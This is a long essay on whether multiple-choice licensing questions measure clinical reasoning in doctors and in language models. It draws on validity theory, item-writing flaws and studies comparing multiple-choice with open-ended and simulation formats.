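# Multiple-Choice Questions as a Measure of Clinical Reasoning, in Doctors and in Language Models

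## Clinical reasoning, licensing questions and what validity means

Doctors in the United States earn their licence partly by answering multiple-choice questions about written patient cases. A typical question describes a patient in a paragraph, asks for the most likely diagnosis or the best next step, and offers four or more answers, one of which is the best. Medical schools and specialty boards use the same format for their examinations. More recently, developers of language models have also used it, reporting scores on sets such as MedQA, a public collection of practice questions in the style of the licensing examination.

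People make two claims about these questions. The first is that a good multiple-choice question measures clinical reasoning (how a clinician gathers and interprets findings, reaches a diagnosis and chooses what to do) and not just memory for facts. Hift (2014) defends this claim forcefully in *Should essays and other “open-ended”-type questions retain a place*, where he argues that a question built around a patient sets off a chain of thought close to the one that practice demands. The second is that a language model with a high score on such questions has medical competence.

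The claim about people does not safely extend to machines, even though the questions and the scoring are the same. A similar problem arises when doctors estimate how well a patient's kidneys work from creatinine, a waste product of muscle that the kidneys clear from the blood. The formula assumes a usual amount of muscle, so the estimate works well in people of ordinary build but misleads in a bodybuilder or someone who has lost a leg. The laboratory can measure creatinine correctly in all of these patients, but the same level can reflect different kidney function depending on how much muscle the patient has.

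Interpreting an examination score also depends on background facts about the people who sit the examination. They cannot memorise a library word for word. They have spent years in training, much of it on hospital wards, and a student who can name the right drug can usually also talk to the patient who needs it. These facts cannot be assumed of a language model, so interpreting its score in the same way requires further premises. The model must not have met the questions, or close copies of them, in its training text. Its method of reaching an answer must also work on patients whose cases have not already been written up in a tidy paragraph. And the skills that the examination does not test, but that tend to accompany a good score in doctors, must accompany one in the model too. All of this may be true of some model, but evidence about medical students cannot show it. A model could also be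 good at clinical work even if the examination were a poor measure of doctors.

### How a clinician reasons

Writers disagree on what "clinical reasoning" covers. Gordon, Rencic and colleagues, in *Advancing the assessment of clinical reasoning across the health professions*, found inconsistent terminology throughout the literature they reviewed. Durning, Dong and colleagues (2015), in *Dual processing theory and expertsʼ reasoning*, give a workable definition: reaching the correct diagnosis, and a treatment strategy that fits the particular patient's circumstances and preferences. They point out that examiners cannot observe this reasoning directly and always have to infer it from something the doctor does. In a multiple-choice exam, examiners infer it from the option the doctor picks on a screen.

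In *Assessing the validity of test scores using response process data*, Yaneva, Clauser and colleagues (2022) rely on a simple framework from the medical educator Bowen for the order of events in clinical reasoning. A patient from the item-writing guide of the National Board of Medical Examiners (NBME, 2021) can illustrate it. He is 32, and his arms and legs have been getting weaker for four days. Suppose he walks into a clinic.

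The doctor starts by gathering data. She asks what else has happened lately, and he mentions a cold ten days ago. She finds that the weakness is equal on both sides and also affects his face. Sensation is normal, but she cannot get a reflex anywhere, and he is taking 42 shallow breaths a minute. Next she represents the problem to herself by summarising the findings as something like "rapid, symmetrical weakness with lost reflexes after an infection". That summary suggests several hypotheses, including Guillain-Barré syndrome, in which the immune system attacks the nerves, myasthenia gravis, polio and muscle inflammation. She tests them against her findings. Myasthenia does not normally affect the reflexes, polio tends to cause uneven weakness, and muscle inflammation usually takes weeks or months to develop. If the findings did not settle it, she would work out what information was missing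 and get it. Then she chooses management, where his breathing matters more than the name of the disease because his breathing muscles may be failing. *Assessment of management reasoning* (Cook, Durning and colleagues, 2025) treats management reasoning as a distinct subset of clinical reasoning.

In real consultations, the information a clinician gathers and the hypotheses they form shape each other. *Developing and Validating a Coding Scheme for Clinical Reasoning in History Taking* (2026) describes how the first few cues bring a small set of hypotheses to mind, which then guide what the clinician asks next. Gathering data is therefore part of the reasoning. For example, a doctor who doesn't think of Guillain-Barré syndrome may not ask whether the patient recently had a cold.

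In all this she draws on a stock of illness scripts, which are compact mental summaries of the symptoms, findings and other features that go with one diagnosis. Psychologists who study how doctors use this knowledge usually work with dual-process theory. It distinguishes non-analytic reasoning (also "System 1"), the fast and effortless recognition of a familiar pattern, from analytic reasoning ("System 2"), the slow and deliberate comparison of possibilities. A neurologist might recognise the man's condition before he has finished talking, while a student would have to go through the possible diagnoses one at a time. Summarising earlier research, Durning and colleagues report that the best predictor of diagnostic success is the quality of non-analytic reasoning, in particular whether the right diagnosis comes to mind at all, and that the most common source of error is a failure to slow down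 when recognition is not enough.

This blurs the contrast between "reasoning" and "mere recall". Good doctors use expert recognition, which is a kind of retrieval from memory. *Developing a viva exam to assess clinical reasoning in pre-registration osteopathy students* reports that specialists in the field have no evidence for a general problem-solving skill independent of medical content. The same case can be a puzzle to a student and familiar to a specialist, so the sort of thinking a question calls for depends on who is answering and can't be determined from its text alone.

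### Bloom's levels and Miller's pyramid

Arguments about multiple choice often draw on two schemes that educators use to classify what a test demands. The revised version of Bloom's taxonomy ranks mental operations in six levels: remembering, understanding, applying, analysing, evaluating and creating. Hift follows the convention that questions at the bottom two levels are low-level, applying is intermediate, and the top three are high-level. Many writers instead use only two categories, and call a question higher-order if it requires applying, analysing or evaluating information rather than recalling a fact.

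NBME also makes a single distinction, between recalling a fact and applying knowledge, and illustrates it with one topic written both ways. In the recall version, the examinee reads that a woman has a blood clot in a vein and has to choose the treatment. In the application version, the examinee reads about a 47-year-old woman who takes an oral contraceptive, got off a ten-hour flight a day ago, and has shortness of breath and one swollen calf. The examinee has to work out what is wrong before knowing about treatments helps. NBME adds that recall questions tend to be clinically backwards, because patients do not tell a doctor their disease and ask what symptoms to expect.

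Miller's pyramid sorts assessments by what the candidate has to do. At the lowest level, "knows", the candidate recalls the facts. At the next, "knows how", the candidate works out on paper what the facts imply for a case. At the third, "shows how", the candidate might examine an actor who plays a patient. At the top, "does", the candidate works with real patients in ordinary practice. On the usual reading, a written question reaches "knows how" at best, and critics often put multiple choice lower.

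Pusic (2024) objects to ranking the pyramid's levels by worth and treats each as a different view of competence. He sees multiple-choice questions as small simulations that a test designer could use to estimate, for example, how often a particular emergency doctor misses pneumonia. *Assessing Clinical Reasoning*, a guide for clinical teachers, similarly holds that no level should take precedence. That seems right about worth, but a candidate who picks the correct treatment from a list has not yet shown that she would give it on a night shift to a frightened patient with an incomplete chart.

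### The licensing examination and its questions

The United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE) belongs jointly to the Federation of State Medical Boards and NBME, and state licensing authorities use its results in deciding whom to license. It has three parts, called Steps. As USMLE (2026) describes them, Step 1 assesses whether candidates understand and can apply the sciences basic to medicine, Step 2 Clinical Knowledge (Step 2 CK) assesses the clinical knowledge needed to care for patients under supervision, and Step 3 assesses the knowledge needed to practise without supervision. According to the American Medical Association's *USMLE® Step 1 & 2*, candidates generally take Step 1 before their clinical placements, Step 2 CK after them, and Step 3 after the first year of residency, the hospital training that follows medical school.

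Step 1 has 280 multiple-choice questions and Step 2 CK has 316, each taken in a single day, according to USMLE's *Test Delivery Software Updates for Step 2 CK and Step 1* (2026). Step 3 takes two days and has 412, plus 13 or 14 case simulations in which the candidate has 10 or 20 minutes to manage a patient on screen. A doctor who passes all three at the first attempt has faced just over a thousand multiple-choice questions. In 2021 the programme dropped a further part, Step 2 Clinical Skills, in which candidates met people acting as patients, according to *The United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE)* by the study-materials company AMBOSS.

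Test makers call a single question an item, and the case of the weak young man is a standard one. Its text, the stem, consists of a clinical vignette (the short written patient case) followed by a lead-in, here a request for the most likely diagnosis. The options come after the stem. The correct option, Guillain-Barré syndrome, is the key. The other four, which include polio and myasthenia gravis, are distractors, wrong answers that the writer means to be plausible. A distractor need not be entirely wrong, because NBME requires only that experts could rank all the options from least to most likely and would agree on which is most likely.

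The guide also has a rule that question writers should cover the options and check that someone who knows the subject could answer from the vignette and lead-in alone. The rule is meant to limit cueing, the help that the listed options give towards the right answer, but it can't eliminate cueing because candidates see the options in the examination. USMLE's *Multiple-Choice Questions*, a page of advice for candidates, recommends thinking of an answer first and then looking for it among the options. Alternatively, it suggests striking out the options that are clearly wrong and choosing the best of the rest. A doctor in a clinic can also rule out possibilities, but she has to think of them herself.

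### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how consistent candidates' scores would be if they retook the test with equivalent questions or markers. It depends heavily on the number of cases. A doctor who handles chest pain well may be poor with rashes, which educators call case specificity. Scores on a test with only a few long cases therefore depend too much on which cases are chosen. NBME advises that a written test typically needs 100 or more multiple-choice items for a reproducible score. Much of the format's appeal is that one test can cover many cases. From the 1960s to the 1980s, examiners tried elaborate simulations in which the candidate had to request every piece of information. Durning and colleagues recount that these proved seriously flawed for licensing decisions, partly because of problems with reliability.

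A score is valid if it supports the conclusion that someone wants to draw from it. A reliable score is not always valid. An exam of three hundred questions on the heart would rank candidates very consistently, but it would be a bad basis for licensing general doctors.

Testing specialists now define validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support a particular interpretation of a score for a particular use. Validity is not a property of the test itself, so "Is the USMLE valid?" cannot be answered until someone specifies the conclusion to be drawn from the score. One interpretation of a Step 2 CK score is that a graduate knows enough to treat patients under supervision. Concluding from identical questions and answers that a chatbot can safely advise patients would be a different interpretation. Each new use of a score needs its own evidence, so support for the first interpretation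 does not carry over to the second.

Hift lists five kinds of evidence that can bear on an interpretation of test scores. One kind, content evidence, comes from comparing the questions with the work they are meant to represent. For example, the published plan for Step 2 CK assigns 16 to 20 per cent of the items to diagnosis and 8 to 12 per cent to drug treatment, and a panel of doctors can judge whether those proportions reasonably reflect the job.

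Evidence from the response process concerns how test-takers arrive at their answers. Yaneva and colleagues show why it matters with an algebra question that asks a pupil to solve an equation for *x* and choose among five values. She can solve the equation, or she can try each value until one fits. Both methods get the mark, but only solving the equation supports a conclusion about her algebra. They also caution, following the measurement theorists Kane and Mislevy, that such evidence is much better at refuting an interpretation than at proving it. Finding that candidates work backwards from the options would cast serious doubt on the claim that they are reasoning clinically, whereas finding that they read the case carefully first would support the claim without proving it.

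Evidence from internal structure concerns how the items behave together. If weaker candidates get an item right more often than stronger ones do, it may have the wrong key, or it may measure something that the rest of the test does not. Evidence from relations to other variables concerns whether scores agree with other measures of the same ability and whether high scorers later look after patients better. Most people have this kind of evidence in mind when they ask whether a test "works", and several large studies of practising doctors have examined the link with patient care. The consequences of using the score are also evidence, but they count against an interpretation only when they result from a fault in what the test measures. Suppose many candidates who read English slowly fail a licensing examination. The interpretation stands if they failed because they lacked medical knowledge, however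 unwelcome the result, but not if they failed because needlessly long answer options made the examination a measure of reading speed.

The five kinds cannot replace each other. A strong link between examination scores and patients' survival would be an excellent reason to use the examination for licensing, but it would not show how the candidates reached their answers.

### Two ways a score can mislead

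Clinical reasoning is what testing specialists call a construct, an ability that a test is meant to measure but that nobody can observe directly. A score can misrepresent this ability if the test leaves out part of it or rewards something that is not part of it.

Leaving out part of what a test is meant to measure is called construct underrepresentation. The doctor who saw the man with weak limbs had to think to ask about a recent infection and test his reflexes, but the exam vignette gives the infection and the missing reflexes in its first few lines, already sifted from everything else he might have mentioned. A candidate who would never have tested his reflexes gets the same mark as one who would. USMLE's *Step 2 CK Exam Content* assigns no items to taking a history and examining the patient, and leaves them to Steps 1 and 3. Even there, a multiple-choice item can only test whether a candidate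 can pick the next question or part of the examination from a list.

Daniel, Rencic and colleagues (2019), in *Clinical Reasoning Assessment Methods*, reviewed methods of testing clinical reasoning and concluded that different methods suit different components of it, so a training programme has to combine several. *Learning a Way of Thinking*, an article on nursing and midwifery education in five European countries, reports that Daniel and colleagues rated multiple choice mediocre to weak for gathering information, generating hypotheses and representing the problem, and stronger for diagnosis and management. The three weak areas are the first three things the doctor did in the clinic. A licensing board can manage this gap because teachers and supervisors have watched the candidate do those things for years.

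When a test rewards something other than the skill it is meant to measure, the result is called construct-irrelevant variance. The NBME guide gives an example in which a confused 58-year-old man with a history of heavy drinking describes the world as "unreal", and the candidate has to name the symptom. The key, "derealization", is the only option that contains "real", so a student who has never heard of the term can get the mark by matching it to "unreal". The guide calls this a clang clue and lists several similar faults, including a key that is longer than its distractors and options that do not fit the grammar of the lead-in.

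Editors can remove clues like these, and NBME editors review items for them. But their list covers the shortcuts that human students take. A language model learns from patterns in enormous amounts of text, and it may pick up clues in the wording of questions and options that no student would notice and no editor has thought to look for.

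## What the questions ask for: evidence from their content

An examiner can turn one medical fact into two quite different questions, as NBME does with the treatment of a blood clot. Another example is prednisone, a steroid that is a usual first treatment for immune thrombocytopenic purpura, a condition in which the immune system destroys the platelets that help blood to clot. The examiner could name the disease and ask which of five drugs is the usual first treatment. Hift calls recall questions like this one, with no patient in them, "context-free", a term borrowed from the assessment researchers Schuwirth and Van der Vleuten. In a context-rich question, the examiner describes someone with nosebleeds and hardly any platelets, never names the disease, and asks what to do.

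Hift gives an example of the context-rich kind from a final-year paper in internal medicine. A 24-year-old woman comes into hospital after a short spell of nosebleeds. Her temperature is 36.9°C. She has wasting, swollen lymph nodes throughout her body, mild thrush in her mouth without trouble swallowing, and a rash of small purple spots. Her platelet count is 8.3 × 10⁹ per litre (anything below about 150 × 10⁹ is low). The candidate must choose the most urgent treatment from antiretroviral therapy, fluconazole (an antifungal drug), imipenem (a powerful antibiotic), prednisone and a platelet transfusion.

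In Hift's analysis, the candidate has to make these inferences:

1. The swollen nodes and the thrush, in a place where HIV is common, mean that she very probably has HIV.
2. The nosebleeds, purple spots and tiny platelet count suggest immune thrombocytopenic purpura.
3. She probably does not have a severe bacterial infection or thrush in her gullet, which are common in such patients, because she has no fever and can swallow.
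4. Of the conditions she does have, the bleeding disorder needs treatment first.
5. Of the treatments listed, one suits that disorder best.

This reasoning leads to prednisone. The distractors are good because each would be right for a slightly different patient. If she could not swallow, fluconazole would look better, and if she had a high fever, imipenem would. She will need antiretroviral drugs, but they work too slowly to protect her from bleeding this week. Her immune system would destroy most of the transfused platelets, as it has destroyed her own.

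Hift concludes that the question tests all six of Bloom's levels except creating. He calls it "utterly impossible" to recognise the answer without doing the analysis, and he thinks it reasonable to expect that a candidate who answers correctly could manage such a patient.

But he reached this conclusion by analysing the question himself, without watching anyone answer it. His analysis shows that careful reasoning can lead to the answer, but there are also shorter routes. A student who has learned to connect purple spots and very few platelets with this disease, and the disease with steroids, can skip the first and third inferences. She would get the mark without suspecting HIV, the diagnosis that matters most for the patient's future. A doctor on a busy ward in Durban, where Hift works, may have seen enough similar patients to recognise the whole picture at once.

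The first inference also relies on how common HIV is locally, which isn't in the question. A doctor in a country with little HIV might worry first about leukaemia or lymphoma and want to rule them out before giving steroids. Candidates in Durban know where they are sitting the examination, which helps them reach the answer.

Hift's analysis does support the smaller claim that a context-rich question about prednisone gives the candidate a reason to make these inferences, whereas a context-free one can't require any of them.

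### How many questions ask for more than recall

Hift chose a good question to make his point, but an ordinary examination also contains weaker ones. Palmer and Devitt (2007), in *Assessment of higher order cognitive skills in undergraduate education*, graded questions from three examinations at the University of Adelaide. The first, for fourth-year students on a surgical placement, had 50 multiple-choice questions and three modified essay questions, in which a patient's case unfolds in stages and the student writes a short answer at each stage. The other two were final examinations, from which the researchers used only the modified essay papers. They graded the questions on a shortened version of Bloom's scale, in which level 1 is recall, level 2 is understanding and interpreting information, and level 3 is solving a problem in new circumstances.

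Palmer and Devitt placed just over half of the multiple-choice questions at level 1, which is recall. The modified essays did no better, with 51 and 54 per cent of the stages in the two final papers testing recall. Level 3, problem-solving, accounted for 2 per cent of stages in one year and none in the next, although testing problem-solving is the main reason for using modified essays. Palmer and Devitt point out that nobody had taught the contributors how to write such questions, and that students had less than three minutes for each stage, about long enough to write a list.

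Two of Palmer and Devitt's multiple-choice examples show that a question describing a patient can test either recall or judgement. In one, an obese 16-year-old girl has acute pancreatitis, and the student has to choose the likeliest cause from five. Palmer and Devitt graded this as recall. Her age and weight help a little, but a student who has learned the causes of pancreatitis needs little else. In the other, a 68-year-old man who had a heart attack a month ago is in hospital with his third attack of gallbladder inflammation in two years. The student has to decide whether he should have surgery at once, within 48 hours or in five months, or have a different treatment. They graded this as level 3, because the student has to make a judgement about this particular man.

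Palmer, Devitt and two colleagues then examined a more carefully prepared exam, the 2007 paper at the end of Adelaide's fifth year. In *The modified essay question* (2010) they classified 180 multiple-choice questions and 62 essay stages. This time 47 per cent of the multiple-choice questions tested only recall, compared with more than three quarters of the essay stages. The university has since dropped the essay paper.

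The second study is also closer to licensing than the first. About three quarters of its multiple-choice questions came from the bank that the Australian Medical Council uses to examine foreign-trained doctors who want to practise in Australia. Professional writers and reviewers had worked on these questions, yet nearly half of the whole exam paper tested recall. The USMLE keeps its live questions secret, so we can't assume the Adelaide figure applies to it.

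Results elsewhere vary widely. *Assessment of factual recall and higher-order cognitive domains in an open-book medical school examination* covers two years of exam papers at one medical school. Its raters classed about 63 per cent of the items as remembering, most of the rest as understanding, and none as analysing or above. In *Relationships between Bloom's taxonomy, judges' estimation of item difficulty and psychometric properties*, raters put 44 per cent of 119 items at a high level. More than half of the items in clinical subjects such as surgery reached that level, while most of those in basic science and public health were low. Examinations clearly differ, so it is hard to defend a general claim that multiple-choice questions test either recall or higher-order thinking. Some of the variation may also come from differences between the raters.

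### Can anyone tell what level a question is?

Raters who have not trained together agree poorly on a question's level. In *What faculty write versus what students see*, Monrad, Bibler Zaidi and colleagues (2021) asked students, teachers and assessment specialists to label 90 questions as higher or lower order. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, agreement was 0.37 among students, 0.37 among teachers and 0.34 across all three groups. Teachers then wrote 25 new questions, each aimed at a particular level, and 63 per cent of students agreed with the intended level, compared with the roughly 50 per cent expected from guessing.

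Teachers classify questions less accurately when they use all six of Bloom's levels. In *Assessing the Inter-Rater Reliability and Accuracy of Pharmacy Faculty's Bloom's Taxonomy Classifications*, Karpen and Welch (2016) gave pharmacy teachers six sample questions to classify. Agreement among the teachers was 0.25, and they chose the correct level 46 per cent of the time. Merging the six levels into three raised accuracy to 82 per cent.

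Raters agree much more after practice. In *The process of developing a rubric to assess the cognitive complexity* (2020), three markers classified questions written by medical students, discussed their disagreements, refined their criteria and repeated the exercise. Their agreement rose from 0.63 to 0.94 over three rounds. The assessment specialists in the study by Monrad and colleagues, who were used to working as a team, reached 0.90. Palmer and Devitt report agreement of 0.7 to 0.8, but this overstates how well their two raters agreed with each other, because it compares each rater's grades with the final grades they settled on together.

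High agreement means that the raters share a convention, but they could all apply it faithfully and still be wrong about what students do with the question. In *Examining Bloom’s Taxonomy in Multiple Choice Questions*, Stringer, Santen and colleagues (2021) gave 137 first-year medical students 20 practice questions on hormones and glands. Six clinicians and educators had already agreed to label ten of the questions higher-order and ten lower-order. After each question, the students labeled it themselves and rated their confidence in their answer.

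The students' labels matched the official ones 70 per cent of the time. Students who got a question wrong had about three times the odds of calling it higher-order as students who got it right, and less confident students were also more likely to call questions higher-order. Only 1.5 per cent of students missed one question that staff had labelled higher-order, and 81 per cent called it lower-order. Stringer and colleagues think the students recognised a familiar pattern and did not need to analyse anything.

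They may be right, but nobody recorded what the students were thinking. The students had also just finished a review session, so the material was fresh. Some may have used "higher-order" to mean little more than "hard", since they had only been briefly introduced to Bloom's taxonomy. Under any of these explanations, a question's level depends partly on who is answering it, as it does when a student and a specialist see the same case.

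In *Solving Not Answering*, Xiromeriti and Newton (2024) measured who could answer the questions rather than relying on labels. They took recall questions on genetics from a textbook and school-leaving examinations and rewrote them as problems. Each problem described a situation in everyday language and left out a piece of knowledge that the reader had to supply. They then recruited two groups of university students online, one studying relevant subjects and the other unrelated ones, and paid the students a bonus for correct answers when they were allowed to search the web.

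With web access, the students from unrelated subjects got 73 per cent of the original questions right but only 23 per cent of the rewritten ones. Scores also fell among students of relevant subjects, but much less, from 67.5 to 51.5 per cent with web access. So the rewriting made the questions depend on knowledge that an outsider could not quickly look up. The results don't show whether it made anyone reason like a clinician, because the questions were not about patients. The difficulty was also specific to people using a search engine. Xiromeriti and Newton note that ChatGPT correctly answers almost all questions written to the same guidance, except those with new labelled images.

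### Flawed questions and how to repair them

A question meant to test reasoning can fail to do so because of its wording. Under the rules in NBME's *Test-Item Writing*, an item should concern a common or potentially catastrophic problem, and its stem may be long but its options should be short. NBME's *Multiple-Choice-Item Formats* (2003) distinguishes flaws that help candidates who are good at tests, as the clue in "derealization" did, from flaws that make the question harder for reasons unrelated to medicine.

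Negative wording is a common flaw of the second kind. In *Negatively-Worded Multiple Choice Questions*, Chiavaroli (2017) discusses a question about muscle injury that first-year medical students at his university answered in 2006 and 2010. Students had to pick which of five statements was "NOT CORRECT". Four were true, including one that damaged muscle releases enzymes into the blood. The correct answer was the false statement that damage prevents calcium from rising inside the muscle.

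In both years, 77 per cent of students got the question right, but strong students did hardly better on it than weak ones. Testers measure this difference with a discrimination index, which is positive when people who do well on the whole examination tend to get the item right. The usual minimum is 0.20, and this question scored 0.07 and then 0.06. The top student in 2010 answered 99 of the 100 questions correctly and missed only this one. Chiavaroli's explanation is that several strong students overlooked the word "NOT", even though it was in capitals. He can't prove it, but the examiners found nothing wrong with the content that would account for the result.

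One question in an optometry examination asked which eye condition was "LEAST" likely to benefit from tinted lenses. Candidates who answered it correctly did worse on the examination as a whole than those who got it wrong. The most common wrong answer was retinitis pigmentosa, a disease for which tinted lenses are especially useful. Good candidates seem to have answered the question an optometrist normally faces, which is who needs the lenses.

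The muscle question has a deeper fault than its "NOT". A student who covers the options has no way to answer it, because the number of false statements about muscle damage is endless. Changing "NOT CORRECT" to "correct" would not help with that. The writer has to decide which of the five facts is worth testing and build a question around it, perhaps like this:

> A 24-year-old man has sore, weak thighs the day after running down a long hill for the first time. Which enzyme is most likely to be raised in his blood?
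>
> A. Alkaline phosphatase
> B. Amylase
> C. Creatine kinase
> D. Gamma-glutamyl transferase
> E. Lipase

The answer is creatine kinase, which leaks out of damaged muscle. A student who knows the subject can now answer before seeing the options, which are all of one type and similar in length. The student also has to work out that running downhill has damaged the muscle. The question is still fairly easy, and a keen runner may be able to answer it from recall alone. If the writer also wants to test knowledge of calcium, that needs a separate question.

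Flaws are common even in reviewed papers. In their first study, Palmer and Devitt found flaws, mostly minor, in 20 per cent of the multiple-choice questions. The figure in *The modified essay question* was 36 per cent, and the flawed questions included some from the Australian Medical Council. Flaws can also change results. For *The effects of violating standard item writing principles on tests and students* (2005), Downing had three raters classify the items of four basic science examinations as standard or flawed without seeing how students had performed on them. Chiavaroli reports that the flawed items made three of the four examinations harder and left students less likely to pass. Research on nursing examinations found that flaws favoured weaker students. The two findings are compatible because a clue in the options helps students who don't know the answer, while a confusing stem can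 mislead those who do.

### What a vignette leaves out

Even a flawless question would present a case that someone else has already sorted, as with the man with weak limbs. For Hift's patient, whose nosebleed might have looked trivial at first, the sorting included noticing the spots and the wasting, looking in her mouth, asking about swallowing and deciding to do a blood count.

The question also doesn't test the care that follows the choice of prednisone. Someone has to repeat the platelet count over the following days and reconsider if it fails to rise, or if the patient develops a fever while steroids are suppressing her immune system. Someone also has to tell the patient, who is 24, that she needs an HIV test, and answer her questions.

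Hift accepts part of this point and lists gathering data, clinical judgement and professional attitudes among the areas that don't suit multiple choice. He argues that multiple choice does as well as other written formats, and written formats in general are poor at testing how a doctor interacts with a patient.

Other written formats can still require students to come up with their own answers, which a list of options rules out. Palmer and Devitt gave their top grade to an essay stage about a 46-year-old woman who feels full early in meals and has been vomiting for two weeks. Students had to think of what else they would ask her and explain why.

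Adelaide covered the missing skills with a separate practical examination. Its 18 short stations tested skills including history-taking, physical examination, counselling and simple procedures. Ten curriculum experts judged how well each part of the overall examination reproduced the challenges of clinical medicine. Only three were satisfied with the multiple-choice paper, while six were satisfied with the examination as a whole. The experts had seen only a summary of the multiple-choice topics, because the Australian Medical Council's questions were confidential, so their judgement of that paper may partly reflect their existing opinions of the format.

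The USMLE has tried to fill the gap in two ways. One is the set of computer simulations in Step 3. The candidate reads an opening history, chooses which parts of the body to examine, types in the tests and treatments she wants, and moves a clock forward. Results arrive after a delay, and the patient gets better or worse. The candidate again has to choose what to look for and act over time. But she doesn't have to get the history from a patient or explain anything to a frightened person.

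Step 2 Clinical Skills, the part with acted patients, tested those skills. Candidates travelled to a test centre, saw twelve acted patients for up to fifteen minutes each, and wrote up their findings. Examiners assessed how well they gathered information, communicated and spoke English. Nearly all graduates of American medical schools passed, and critics had long questioned whether the examination was worth the fee and the travel. The programme suspended it in 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic and never brought it back, so a candidate can now pass all three Steps without speaking to a real or acted patient.

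## Multiple choice compared with other written tests

An examiner may not be able to tell, even from a close reading, how much a question's options help people answer it. Researchers can find out by giving the same people some questions with options and some without. If multiple choice mainly rewards recognizing the right answer, some students should do well when they are given options and badly when they have to produce the answer themselves.

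### Do the same students do well on both?

Researchers usually answer this with a correlation, which is 1 when scores on two tests rise and fall exactly together and 0 when scores on one are no guide to scores on the other. A raw correlation understates how closely two abilities are related, because luck affects every test. A student may have revised the wrong topic or met a harsh marker, so even two versions of the same essay paper would not correlate at 1. Statisticians therefore estimate what the correlation would be if both tests were perfectly reliable:

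r_true = r_observed / √(reliability₁ × reliability₂)

Suppose scores on a multiple-choice paper and an essay paper correlate at 0.65, and the papers have reliabilities of 0.85 and 0.60. Even if both papers measure exactly the same ability, the highest correlation to expect between them is the square root of 0.85 × 0.60, or about 0.71. Dividing 0.65 by this maximum gives a corrected correlation of about 0.91. The result depends heavily on the reliability estimates. If the essay paper's reliability were 0.50 instead of 0.60, the corrected correlation would be almost exactly 1.

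Hift relies on a 2003 meta-analysis by Rodriguez, which pooled correlations from earlier studies between scores on multiple-choice and open-ended questions, after correcting them for unreliability. The average correlation was 0.92 in the 21 comparisons where both formats used the same question stems, and 0.85 in the 35 where the stems differed.

These correlations are high, but some people could still do better in one format than the other. If both abilities follow a bell curve and correlate at 0.92, about 13 people in 100 will be in the top half for one and the bottom half for the other. At a correlation of 0.85, about 18 in 100 will be.

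Other researchers have used factor analysis, which estimates how many separate abilities are needed to explain a pattern of scores. If writing an answer required a different ability from choosing one, a student's scores on open-ended questions should be more alike than the student's general level would explain. In the studies that Hift reviews, Bennett and colleagues found that one ability generally explained scores in both formats better than two did, and Bridgeman and Rock found a similar result. Thissen and Wainer also found one dominant ability, along with smaller ones that affected only scores on the open-ended questions.

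How closely scores on the two formats agree seems to depend on the subject. In the school examinations that Lissitz and colleagues analysed, they correlated at 0.94 in algebra and biology, 0.83 in US government and 0.74 in English. Traub and Fisher's *On the equivalence of constructed-response and multiple-choice tests* (1977) found a similar pattern when 199 eighth-grade pupils took tests with the same content in different formats. The formats were equivalent for mathematical reasoning, but free-response questions on verbal comprehension showed signs of measuring something slightly different.

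Hift groups medicine with biology and mathematics. Much of medical knowledge probably belongs there, such as which enzyme leaks out of damaged muscle. But summing up a confusing history in one sentence is partly a language task, and these factor analyses came from general education. There is less medical evidence, but it points the same way. According to Hift, Schuwirth and Van der Vleuten concluded that scores in the two formats correlate almost perfectly when context-rich questions cover the same material. When the format stays the same and the material changes, the correlations are low. So the material tested affects candidates' ranking more than the answer format does.

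### Similar rankings, different scores

A high correlation shows that two tests rank people alike, but people can still score higher on one than the other. Five students might score 90, 80, 70, 60 and 50 per cent with answer options, and 70, 60, 50, 40 and 30 per cent without them. The correlation is a perfect 1, yet every student scores 20 points lower without options. If the pass mark is 60 on both tests, four students pass with options and only two pass without them.

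A correlation between the two tests also doesn't show that they require the same thinking. Learner drivers who do best on a theory test may also drive best, because they study and practise most. An instructor could reasonably use the theory test to predict who will drive well, even though answering a question about a junction is a different activity from turning at one. Medical students also pick up facts, vocabulary and ward experience over the same years, so two quite different skills can produce similar rankings among them.

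### Many short questions or a few long ones

Even if open-ended questions measure something extra, they may measure it too poorly to be useful. *On the Relative Value of Multiple-Choice, Constructed Response, and Examinee-Selected Items* (Lukhele, Thissen and Wainer, 1993) analysed the Advanced Placement exams in chemistry and US history, which American school pupils can take for university credit. Each exam's open-ended questions added little information to what its multiple-choice questions gave.

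"Information" here means how much an answer narrows the estimate of a candidate's ability. According to Hift's account of this work, one essay gave about as much information as four to eight multiple-choice questions. An essay gave less than a tenth as much information per minute of testing as an average multiple-choice question, and marking the open-ended answers cost 300 times as much as marking the multiple-choice ones.

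Assessors can also disagree about marks. Hift describes a final examination at Adelaide in which several assessors independently marked the modified essays. Their scores differed significantly on half of the questions, by enough to affect who would fail.

Wainer and Thissen concluded from such results that an accurate measure of nearly the right thing can be better than a poor measure of exactly the right thing. Suppose an essay paper measures clinical reasoning with a reliability of 0.60. Its scores would correlate with candidates' clinical reasoning at √0.60, or about 0.77. Suppose also that a multiple-choice paper with a reliability of 0.85 measures a related ability, which correlates with clinical reasoning at 0.90. Its scores would correlate with clinical reasoning at 0.90 × √0.85, or about 0.83, so it would rank candidates' clinical reasoning more accurately than the essay paper.

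With these reliabilities, the multiple-choice paper keeps its advantage as long as the two abilities correlate above about 0.84. Rodriguez's figure for questions with different stems, 0.85, is barely above that. The argument also concerns the ranking of candidates as a whole. Adding essays would reduce the noise in the essay paper, but no number of extra multiple-choice questions would test a skill that the format leaves out, so a candidate who was strong in everything except that skill would keep passing.

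Examiners faced the same trade-off with patient management problems, older simulations in which candidates had to request each piece of information. These looked much more like clinical work than multiple-choice questions did. But Hift reports that when Norcini and colleagues compared the two formats in 1985, both seemed to measure essentially the same aspects of competence, and multiple choice did so more reliably and efficiently.

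The main trouble was case specificity, since success on one case is a poor guide to success on another. Some invented figures show the effect. Suppose scores on any two long cases correlate at 0.20, and scores on any two multiple-choice questions at only 0.04. If a test has k parts and any two of them correlate at r, its reliability is:

reliability = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

An examiner would need 16 long cases or about 100 multiple-choice questions to reach a reliability of 0.80. The cases would take more than five hours at 20 minutes each, and the questions would take two and a half hours at 90 seconds each. One long case is much more informative than one question, but less informative per minute of testing.

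Gathering information may still be a separate skill that a few hours of simulation can't measure reliably. As a compromise, Step 3 of the USMLE combines a few computer simulations with hundreds of multiple-choice questions, which cover a much wider range of cases.

### Taking the options away

Computers have made it practical to ask hundreds of students for answers only a few words long. These very-short-answer questions keep the clinical vignette of a multiple-choice question but drop the options, so researchers can see what effect the options have.

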